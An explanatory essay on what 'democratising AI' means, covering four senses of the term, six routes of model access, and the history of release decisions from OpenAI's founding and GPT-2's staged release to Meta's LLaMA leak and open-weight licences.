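# Democratising access to frontier AI: what it means and how developers argue for it

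## Four goals called democratisation, and the ways access is given

Companies, governments and campaigners use "democratising AI" to describe several different aims. Some want more people to be able to use artificial intelligence, for example through a free chatbot. Some want more people to build it, for example with a model that anyone can download. Others want more people to share in the money it earns, for example through a scheme for giving away part of an AI company's profits, or to have a say in what its makers do with it, for example through an assembly of randomly chosen citizens that deliberates on rules for AI. A company could fully achieve any one of these aims without pursuing the other three and still describe itself as democratising AI.

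*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of firms that donate open-source software, calls the term "altruism-laden" and notoriously ambiguous. The ambiguity matters in practice because the word suggests voting and public control even when a company is offering an app.

Each of the AI models discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer adjusts during training and which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, while everyone else depends on someone who has both. Much of the argument is therefore about who gets the weights and on what terms. Disagreement is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

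That definition shifts as models improve, but lawmakers need something they can measure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's statute on 29 September 2025. According to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later rounds of training. Under this test, a model above the threshold remains a frontier model long after rivals have overtaken it, and an efficiently trained model could come close to the best without qualifying. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses capability instead. It covers downloadable models that approach or match the current frontier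 in areas where a model could do serious harm.

### Use, development, profits and governance

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of democratisation, based mainly on how AI laboratories talk about it. Several later studies start from these four.

Democratisation of use means making it easier for many people to use AI systems. This is mostly what Microsoft meant when it promised to take AI out of the "ivory towers", and what Stability AI meant when it said its image generator would let billions of people make art. The usual aim is to spread benefits such as entertainment, medical advice for people who live far from a doctor, and help with a formal complaint for people who find writing difficult. Developers also learn from wide use, because the public finds faults and abuses that internal tests would not. The methods are low prices, simple interfaces,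 help fitting the tools into people's work and, in some regions, internet access.

Wide use is not always the best way to spread a tool's benefits, though. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running such a system themselves, and someone could use it to find new toxins. A small group of approved researchers could run it instead, and the resulting medicines could go to anyone who needed them.

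Democratisation of development means making it easier for many people to build, adapt or study AI systems. Its supporters expect faster innovation, products that suit people whom a few large laboratories overlook, and more outside scrutiny of what those laboratories make. Sharing models is the most obvious method. Others are access to computing power, training for people who want to enter the field, tools that let people build software without writing code, and organising joint projects. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, depended on such organisation. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year through BigScience, a project that the start-up Hugging Face coordinated with French government funding.

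Democratisation of profits means spreading the money that AI earns beyond the firms that own it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Firms could donate some of the money, or governments could tax it, perhaps to pay for a universal basic income. Developers could also pay artists and writers through licences for the work used in training. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a firm binds itself in advance to donate a meaningful share of its profits once they pass a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for instance 1%. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so at that level a firm would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded $1 trillion.

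Democratisation of governance means giving the people affected a say in how AI is built, released and used. It responds to the worry that a few fiercely competing companies decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear. Legislation and regulators are the most familiar remedy, but they can stall in political deadlock and their authority ends at the border. Bodies that bring together companies, academics and civil society can work internationally, though their agreements may not be binding. Open consultations hear only from people who choose to take part, which weakens any claim to speak for the public. For that reason, Seger and colleagues rate representative deliberation most highly, in which organisers select people by lot, balance the group to resemble the population, let them question experts and ask them to recommend a decision. The aim is legitimacy, meaning that people accept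 the process as fair even when they dislike the result.

For democratic governance, how a company collects opinions matters less than what it does with them. Surveying users is only market research if the company then does as it likes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) endorses the view that democratic control raises institutional questions that no amount of aggregated feedback can settle.

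### When the public wants less access

The four senses often support one another, but they can conflict, most clearly when people affected by a model want to restrict it. Suppose a citizens' assembly with real authority hears evidence about a model that is good at designing toxins and decides that only licensed laboratories may run it. That decision makes governance more democratic but use and development less so. Democracies make similar decisions in other fields when they restrict medicines and firearms or set speed limits.

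The reverse can happen too. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended letting anyone download the company's image model, Stable Diffusion, by saying that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such powerful technology. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, Seger points out the irony that a single unelected company made this decision on everyone's behalf, about a model people can use to make beautiful pictures or damaging fakes of real individuals.

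This is why Seger and colleagues put governance above the other senses. They argue, roughly, that wider use, wider development and even shared profits are forms of access, and access can do good or harm. Whether more of it is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people who will live with the consequences, and democratic processes are the way to find those out. If such a process leads to restricted access, it makes little sense to call the unrestricted alternative the democratic one. The word "democratisation" also carries the unstated claim that the public would have chosen wide access if asked. Seger and colleagues suggest that a speaker who only means that a product is available to everyone should say "broad accessibility".

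The advice about vocabulary seems right, but the ranking is easier to dispute. It assumes that access gets its worth from the approval of those affected, which advocates of free and open-source software have never quite accepted. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts it as an essential freedom to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and that would include the permission of a majority. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, lists this older idea of freedom among the reasons people want open AI, along with scientific progress and the fear of concentrated power. On this view, a vote to ban a download could be democratic and still wrong. Seger and colleagues have a partial reply, since they count constitutional protection for individuals and minorities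 among democratic processes, but they do not say whether running a powerful model is a liberty that a constitution should protect.

A more practical objection is that no assembly with authority over frontier AI exists, and until one does, "governance first" may mean that the companies keep deciding. Tse and colleagues count downloadable models as themselves a contribution to governance, because they enlarge the set of people with influence over how AI is developed and evaluated. This is partly right, since a university that holds the weights can check a developer's claims without the developer's permission. But *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rightly notes that publishing the weights does not settle who governs the data, computing power or documentation that went into them.

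Timing is another reason for the ranking, at least for decisions about release. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but once they are published, nobody can recall the copies. If the public deliberates only after release, it can no longer choose to keep the model closed. A company or a government can withdraw a free app or reverse a price cut, so the case for asking the public beforehand is weaker there.

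### What researchers mean by the word

Researchers, like companies, use the term loosely. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined how scientists use it in machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched for words containing "democra" in papers from before 24 November 2023, drawn from the main archive of NLP research and three leading machine-learning conferences. After removing names of organisations, examples from data sets and other accidental matches, they had 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

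Democratisation was by far the most common theme, with 213 papers. For each, the researchers recorded what was supposed to cause the democratisation and what its goal was. They found no cause in 59% of the papers (about 126) and no goal in 75% (about 160). One typical excerpt mentions "democratizing the cost of pretraining", the long and expensive first phase of training, without further explanation. The causes named were usually savings in computing power, time or money, and the goals were usually more access, or use by people without expertise. Papers that mentioned democracy in some other connection discussed debate, deliberation and collective decisions instead.

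The main finding, that "democratisation" mostly means access, looks reliable, since two annotators sorted the excerpts by theme and agreed almost perfectly. The figures on causes and goals are somewhat less reliable because one person did that coding alone. But a close reading of 30 whole papers supported the same conclusion, as none of them considered what was being democratised or planned how to do it. About three-quarters of the papers that mention democracy do so exactly once. A passing phrase in an introduction leaves little room for a theory, and its author may well have had a fuller idea than they wrote down.

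The study is only indirect evidence about companies, because it counts conference papers and not product launches, letters to shareholders or testimony to legislators, where the word is used for different purposes and the speaker has something to sell. Subramonian and colleagues quote OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to explain their interest in the question, but they did not sample corporate statements. Seger and colleagues used such statements as illustrations and did not count them either. The 59% and 75% figures therefore cannot be applied to AI firms. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) interprets business usage more harshly, arguing that democratisation there means businesses lease access while the owner keeps control. This is a critic's interpretation and is not based on a count, but it fits some of the ways developers give access.

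### Six ways of giving access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common contrast between "open" and "closed" release a false dichotomy. The usual alternative is a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses seven. Both scales classify systems by the technical form of access. Price and vetting also affect who can use a model, and when they are included, six routes cover most of what developers offer.

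| Route | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | The developer's own staff and systems | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Vetted access | People and organisations the developer has approved | Approved users see outputs; the developer may show auditors more | The developer; approved users only as far as it allows | The developer, from one user or from all |
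| Paid hosted access | Anyone who pays, where the developer sells the service | Users see outputs | The developer; some services let customers fine-tune | The developer |
| Free hosted access | Anyone with a connection, within the limits the developer sets | Users see outputs | The developer | The developer |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, or a customer of any firm that hosts the model, within the licence | Anyone can study the weights, but not necessarily the training data or code | Anyone, within the licence | Nobody, once copies have spread |
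| Open-source AI | As for open weights, for any purpose | Anyone can study the weights, the code and an account of the training data | Anyone, up to building an equivalent from scratch | Nobody, once copies have spread |

An internal-only model is one that a company uses but does not release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places such models at the closed end of its spectrum, and Solaiman notes that outsiders may not even know that one exists. Public scrutiny then depends entirely on what the company chooses to disclose.

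Vetted, paid and free access are all forms of hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's computers and people reach it through an app or through other software that sends requests to a programming interface (API). Hosting makes vetting workable because the developer can see what each user is doing and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Vetting people for a download is much less reliable, because an approved user can pass the file on. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers approved case by case, and within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

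Users of a hosted model can study its behaviour but not its internal workings. Testing can still reveal a surprising amount, and the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running standard tests through the API. But some research into how models work requires access to the weights. Users are also limited in how they can modify a hosted model. A few developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customers' own examples, but the altered version stays on the developer's machines and under its rules.

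Because the developer keeps control of a hosted model, it can repair a newly discovered flaw for every user at once. It can just as easily raise the price, retire a version that a hospital or school relies on, or stop offering the model in a country.

The developer gives up that power when it releases a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines and keep using a version that suits them. They can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see them do it. Websites that host the files can take them down, which will stop a casual user but not someone who already has a copy. Most people need more than a download to use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it usable, and estimates that the processors needed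 to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost $200,000 or more. Many people instead use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. Unlike with ordinary hosted access, several companies can host the same model, so a customer of one can move to another.

The licences that come with weights can also limit the claim that "anyone can modify" a model, though courts have hardly tested them. Some are permissive and require little more than keeping a copyright notice. Others set conditions, and Lambert gives examples from October 2026. The licences for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to get a separate agreement. Llama 4's licence requires developers to put "Llama" in the names of models they derive from it. The terms of Google's older Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely, a condition it dropped when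 it moved Gemma 4 to a standard open-source licence.

The developer of an open-source AI model publishes not only the weights but also the code and the information about training data that others need to study and rebuild the model. Companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* corrects this usage, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested the definition, research models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo met it, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok did not.

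Whether open-source AI must include its training data is still disputed. The Open Source Initiative lets developers withhold data they cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, but they must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine. Critics answer that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without the data itself. Lambert's own definition, at least on paper, matches the critics' position because it requires training data and code as well as weights.

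Control passes from the developer to other people further down the table, but the number of users does not rise accordingly. A free app can reach far more people than a fully open research model, yet it gives them no more insight into the system than a paying customer has, and sometimes less. Someone who cares about use and someone who cares about development can therefore disagree about which of the two is more democratic.

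### One model, four scores

The scores can diverge widely, as they do for an invented company called Larkfield. It offers one of the world's most capable models as a free chat app, which a billion people use. But the weights are private, the profits go to shareholders, and nobody outside the company sets or vetoes its rules.

Larkfield scores very well on use, since a billion people is about one in eight of everyone alive. The score would fall a little if the free app ran a weaker model than subscribers get, as is common. It also depends on a decision the company could reverse at any time.

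A free chatbot does little to democratise AI development, though perhaps not nothing. Outsiders cannot study its weights, adapt them or build on them independently. But Seger and colleagues count tools that help inexperienced people write software as a way of democratising development, and a good free chatbot is such a tool because it lets more people make things with AI.

Larkfield's score for profits depends on which label is used. Seger's blog post called this goal "benefits" and included the gains of communities that adopt AI. Larkfield would earn some credit under that label, because a shopkeeper who saves an hour a day on bookkeeping has gained something. The full paper uses the label "profits", which covers only the money the company makes, and Larkfield's owners keep all of it. The narrower label is more useful here because nearly every popular free product would count as sharing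 the wealth under the broader one.

Larkfield has not democratised governance at all. Its billion users can rate answers, and the company may learn a good deal from the ratings, but it alone decides what to do about them, and the users have no means of acting together.

A single change can affect each score differently. If Larkfield published its weights, the development score would rise sharply and rival hosts might earn some of the money, but the governance score would not change, because the company would have made an irreversible decision without consulting anyone. If it signed a Windfall Clause, the profits score would stay at zero while earnings were below the clause's trigger. Giving a citizens' assembly binding authority over the model's riskiest functions would raise the governance score, but the use score would fall if the assembly voted to keep those functions from most of the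 billion users.

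## 2015 to 2021: from open publication to paid access

In its announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no product or shareholders, and it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". More concretely, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including the co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said they had committed $1 billion.

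The statement did not promise to publish every model or to keep publishing indefinitely. It may also have been more cautious at first. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. In that copy, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now omits "safely". The company probably edited the page later, though the two versions may have differed from the start.

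Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous. He pointed Musk to a blog post on the subject, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised its argument. If AI at some point improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such AI. He wrote that "open" meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

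The full exchange, a document from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI (2024) had already quoted Sutskever's email in its response to the suit, as proof that Musk never expected the company to open-source its most advanced systems. In the main text of that post, the quotation ends just before the remark about recruitment.

The email supports OpenAI on the narrow point that Musk agreed. But a researcher deciding where to work in 2016 could read the public encouragement to publish but not the email. The announcement sounded like a commitment to democratise development, while in the email OpenAI committed only to sharing the benefits. OpenAI made the change public in 2018, when it warned in its charter that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

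### The cloud companies' version

When Microsoft and Google began to talk about democratising AI, they meant putting it into their products and renting out the tools to make more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the goal at a conference in Atlanta in September 2016. In the transcript, *Satya Nadella: Microsoft Ignite 2016*, he compares the project to the printing press, which by his figures increased the number of books in the world from 30,000 to 12 million in fifty years. Microsoft's plan had four parts. The first was Cortana, a voice assistant that already had 133 million monthly users. Second, Office 365 and the sales software Dynamics 365 would gain features such as an inbox that picks out important mail. Third, developers could use ready-made services for recognising speech and images. Fourth, they could rent computing power on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to build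 their own models.

One of Nadella's examples was Uber, which had just started using Microsoft's image recognition to check its drivers' identities from selfies. Nadella presented this as a safety measure for drivers and passengers, and it may well have been one, but it also gave Uber a new tool for checking on its drivers.

Google followed in March 2017. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, defined democratising AI as lowering the barriers to entry and reaching "the largest community of developers, users and enterprises" (Li, 2017, *Welcome Kaggle to Google Cloud*). She was writing about Google's purchase of Kaggle, a website with more than 800,000 data scientists and machine-learning enthusiasts. *Announcing Google Cloud Video Intelligence API, and more Cloud Machine Learning updates* (Li, 2017) lists the products on sale that day, including a service that finds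 objects in videos, a platform for training models, and a laboratory where customers could work alongside Google's experts.

Google also open-sourced TensorFlow, its library for building models, in 2015 (Petersen, 2017, *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI*). The free library helped to sell Google's paid platform, which trained TensorFlow models. *Cloud AutoML*, a later Google product announcement, describes that platform as being for developers who already knew machine learning. The platform lowered the barrier for people who had the skills but lacked a data centre, which is a real but fairly narrow kind of democratisation.

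OpenAI became one of these customers within a year of its founding. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) said in *OpenAI and Microsoft* that OpenAI would run most of its large experiments on Azure, using thousands or tens of thousands of machines. They also praised Microsoft's belief in "democratizing access to AI". Microsoft soon used OpenAI's choice to advertise Azure to other potential customers.

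### GPT-2, one size at a time

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. Given an opening, it could often continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI had made four versions but published only the smallest, and it withheld the weights of the other three, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It conceded that others could rebuild the model, but said that delay would at least limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what to publish.

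According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its February position in May, when it planned a "staged release" of the larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Outside partners had studied the risks, and OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
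| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text barely more credible than the previous version's, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports their findings and OpenAI's own.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether people believed GPT-2's text. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles the readers saw, as a propagandist might.

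In a second study, Kreps and McCain used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away, though one objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. The test was narrow because every story continued the first sentence of the same article about a North Korean cargo ship, and the three averages are not compared with a rating for a human-written story.

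OpenAI took the small difference in credibility between the last two versions, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is sound for that one step, but it exposes a weakness of releasing in stages. Credibility had risen more, by 0.65 points, between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI had published the 774-million version in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up these scores. When a developer compares each version only with the one before, every step can look minor even if the steps add up to a substantial change.

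OpenAI found little evidence that GPT-2 was being misused, but its search was limited. It monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases. Those discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such a search would not have detected governments and serious criminals. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that the model could serve propagandists. They trained it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a usable system might need at least 99.9%.

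Reactions at the time differed by profession. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even if this model was not especially risky. The complaint about publicity had some basis. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had used the full model before OpenAI released its research, and that headlines about a "robot apocalypse" followed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

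Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, raised the objection most relevant to democratisation. Anandkumar told VentureBeat that withholding GPT-2 would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups from copying it. Later events partly supported this. By August, Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size of GPT-2. But students at Brown University also built and published a copy, partly to show that they could, so the barrier was lower than Anandkumar had feared.

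In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that had nonetheless led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing stronger systems gradually so that society can adjust. Nothing known about GPT-2 contradicts his view that the worry was misplaced. But a harmless outcome does not show that the caution was unreasonable in February 2019, when nobody had watched the public use such a model. OpenAI also carried forward only part of the method, because it eventually released GPT-2's full weights but did not plan to do the same for its next model.

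Staged release also depends on preventing leaks before the later stages. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI opened a hosted version and before the company planned to publish them.

### Why GPT-3 had no download

By OpenAI's own account in its dispute with Musk, it realised in early 2017 that its goal would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power a year. Despite the $1 billion announced at the start, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from others. In late 2017, Musk and the other founders agreed to create a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018.

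OpenAI set up that company in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2. The non-profit kept control, and the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. By May 2020, as TechTalks reported, Microsoft had built one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, after the Microsoft deal. That counts against the suspicion, invited by the closeness of these dates, that it had withheld the model in order to sell it.

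GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and in June 2020 OpenAI offered it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights.

The first reason was revenue, which would help pay for research, safety and policy work. This is easy to believe given the sums above. Publishing the weights would have let any cloud company sell the same model without paying for its training. But this reason explains why OpenAI needed an API and does not show that the public was better off with one. Seeking revenue also conflicted with the founding statement, in which OpenAI had said that freedom from financial obligations would keep its research focused on people's good.

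OpenAI's second reason was that such a large model is expensive and difficult to run, so a download would mainly benefit big companies, while an API would also let small ones use it. This is a good argument for offering an API but a weak one for offering nothing else, because OpenAI could have done both and let small companies choose between its service and those of rival hosts. The API also opened as a private trial, which most small companies could not use at first. Researchers fared little better, since the academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. When OpenAI (2024) explained the decision to a US government agency, it quoted its reasons about revenue and misuse but omitted the one about small companies.

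Control of misuse is the most persuasive of the three. OpenAI approved customers and their uses in advance, asking how open-ended an application was and who its users would be, and it could cut off anyone who turned to harassment or spam. Its best example comes from later models. By its own account, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it could not have done if they had been running copies on their own machines. The drawback is that OpenAI's reviewers also decide which legitimate uses may go ahead, and the people they turn down cannot run the model elsewhere.

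Revenue and control of misuse were both reasons to choose the API, so that choice does not show which mattered more to OpenAI. A hint came that September, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, under a licence Microsoft described as exclusive, while other customers kept using the API. The licence fits the safety argument, because a trusted partner with strong security is a smaller risk than a public download. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, and no university or small company could offer anything comparable in return for the same terms.

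### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

American non-profits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return, which the authorities can use to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 description was close to the founding statement and added that OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

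The return for 2018 dropped that promise, along with the aim of building AI "as part of a larger community". The return for 2020 shortened "benefit humanity as a whole" to "benefit humanity". A larger change came in the return for 2021, which replaced the goal to "help the world build safe AI technology" with one for OpenAI itself to "develop and responsibly deploy" that technology. The 2022 version added that its AI should benefit humanity "safely", and the 2023 version made no changes. The return for 2024 reduced the statement to one sentence, that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It no longer mentioned safety or freedom from the need for financial return.

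The edits follow the company's behaviour fairly closely, but they are poor evidence of which came first. A charity normally files its return the year after the one it covers, so OpenAI may have deleted the promise of openness either before or after it withheld GPT-2. The financial phrase stayed in the returns for 2019 to 2023, even though the non-profit then controlled a company with investors to repay. That may have been defensible for a return that described only the non-profit, but few readers would have guessed from it that the company had investors.

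### A public computer, and whose cloud it would run on

By 2021 an academic who wanted to study the largest language models could apply to a company for access or try to train one, which few universities could afford. A US law that took effect in January 2021 called for a task force to plan a third option, a National AI Research Resource that would give researchers shared computing power and data. The proposal again aimed to lower barriers to entry, this time with public money. Fei-Fei Li, who had returned to Stanford University from Google, was among its leading advocates and joined the task force.

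In October 2021, the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, and the research institute Data & Society objected that the resource would probably rent its computing power from the few cloud companies that already dominated AI. Public money would go to those companies, and new researchers would learn to work on their platforms. The two institutes argued that this would strengthen the industry's hold on the field, even as more people did AI research.

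The strength of the objection depends on who owns the machines. The government already ran supercomputers at its national laboratories, and building the resource on those would have sent much less money to the cloud companies. Renting was quicker, though, and the commercial clouds had the software that AI researchers already used. Supporters could also fairly reply that a student with rented processors can do more than a student with none. But AI Now and Data & Society were asking who would set the terms on which that student worked.

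## 2022 to 2025: free model downloads and what companies gained from them

Researchers who could not get into OpenAI's academic programme gained an alternative in May 2022, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared a language model with as many parameters as GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta offered outsiders the weights and code, along with its engineers' day-by-day log of the training run.

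Access was narrower than that title suggests. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta gave the full model only to researchers it had approved, and only for non-commercial work. By late July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied, and Meta had granted access to 668 recipients in 49 countries (Meta, 2022). Its staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who had published before, wrote from an institutional email address and described their research in detail. These criteria were a sensible way to screen out impostors, but they also favoured people already established in the field.

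BLOOM, which the volunteers of BigScience released that July, went further in democratising development because outsiders helped to build it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds contributed directly to the project's releases. They worked in 30 groups, wrote an ethical charter together and trained the model on a French public supercomputer. Le Scao and colleagues also argue that design choices in a widespread technology shape people's lives much as regulations do, except that nobody consults those people. BigScience only partly solved that problem, because the people who had a say in the project were volunteers with time and relevant skills, and most people affected by a language model have neither.

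In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good gaming computer. The licence allowed commercial use but, as Willison (2022) noted, barred users from breaking the law, generating false information or discriminating against people. The software included an adjustable filter for unwanted images. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to Congress, said the purpose of open release was "to promote access for all". The company also ran a hosted version and sold access through an API, and it raised $101 million from investors in October 2022.

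### LLaMA, the leak and the licences

Meta used the word again in February 2023, when Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) predicted in *LLaMA* that their model would "help democratize the access and study of LLMs" (large language models) because it could run on a single graphics processor. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. Touvron and colleagues achieved this by training small models on far more text than usual, which made training more expensive for Meta but made the model cheaper for others to run. Few universities could have repeated the work, since training the largest version would have taken 2,048 processors about three weeks.

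Meta again approved researchers one by one. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that after the weights leaked, Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds, while defending its release strategy.

In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models help researchers find faults and stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they said that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks, and pointed out that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to Meta's commercial success. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA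 had weaker safeguards, but it is little evidence of harm, since a fraudster can write such a note unaided.

Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including businesses. The conditions on these releases changed a good deal over three years.

| Release | Who could get the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Researchers approved by Meta | Non-commercial research only |
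| BLOOM, July 2022 | Anyone | No use for a list of harmful purposes |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Anyone | No use for a list of harmful purposes |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Researchers approved by Meta, until the leak | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who accepted Meta's terms | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; no using it to improve other language models; a list of banned uses |
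| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Anyone who accepted Meta's terms | As for Llama 2, except that developers may use it to improve other models if the names of those they distribute begin with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Anyone | Little beyond keeping a copyright notice |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Anyone who accepted Meta's terms, with an exception in the European Union | As for Llama 3.1, but EU residents and companies get no rights to models that handle images as well as text, except as users of finished products |
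| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Anyone | Little beyond keeping copyright notices |

The early conditions restricted what people could do with a model. With Llama 2, Meta added conditions that mainly affected its competitors. Companies with more than 700 million users needed Meta's permission to use the model, and *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) listed Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat among the services above or near that threshold. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, only user numbers in the month before the release counted, so a start-up that later grew to a billion users could keep using that version without asking. The licence also banned using Llama 2 to improve other language models, which prohibited rivals from distilling it, or training their own models on its outputs.

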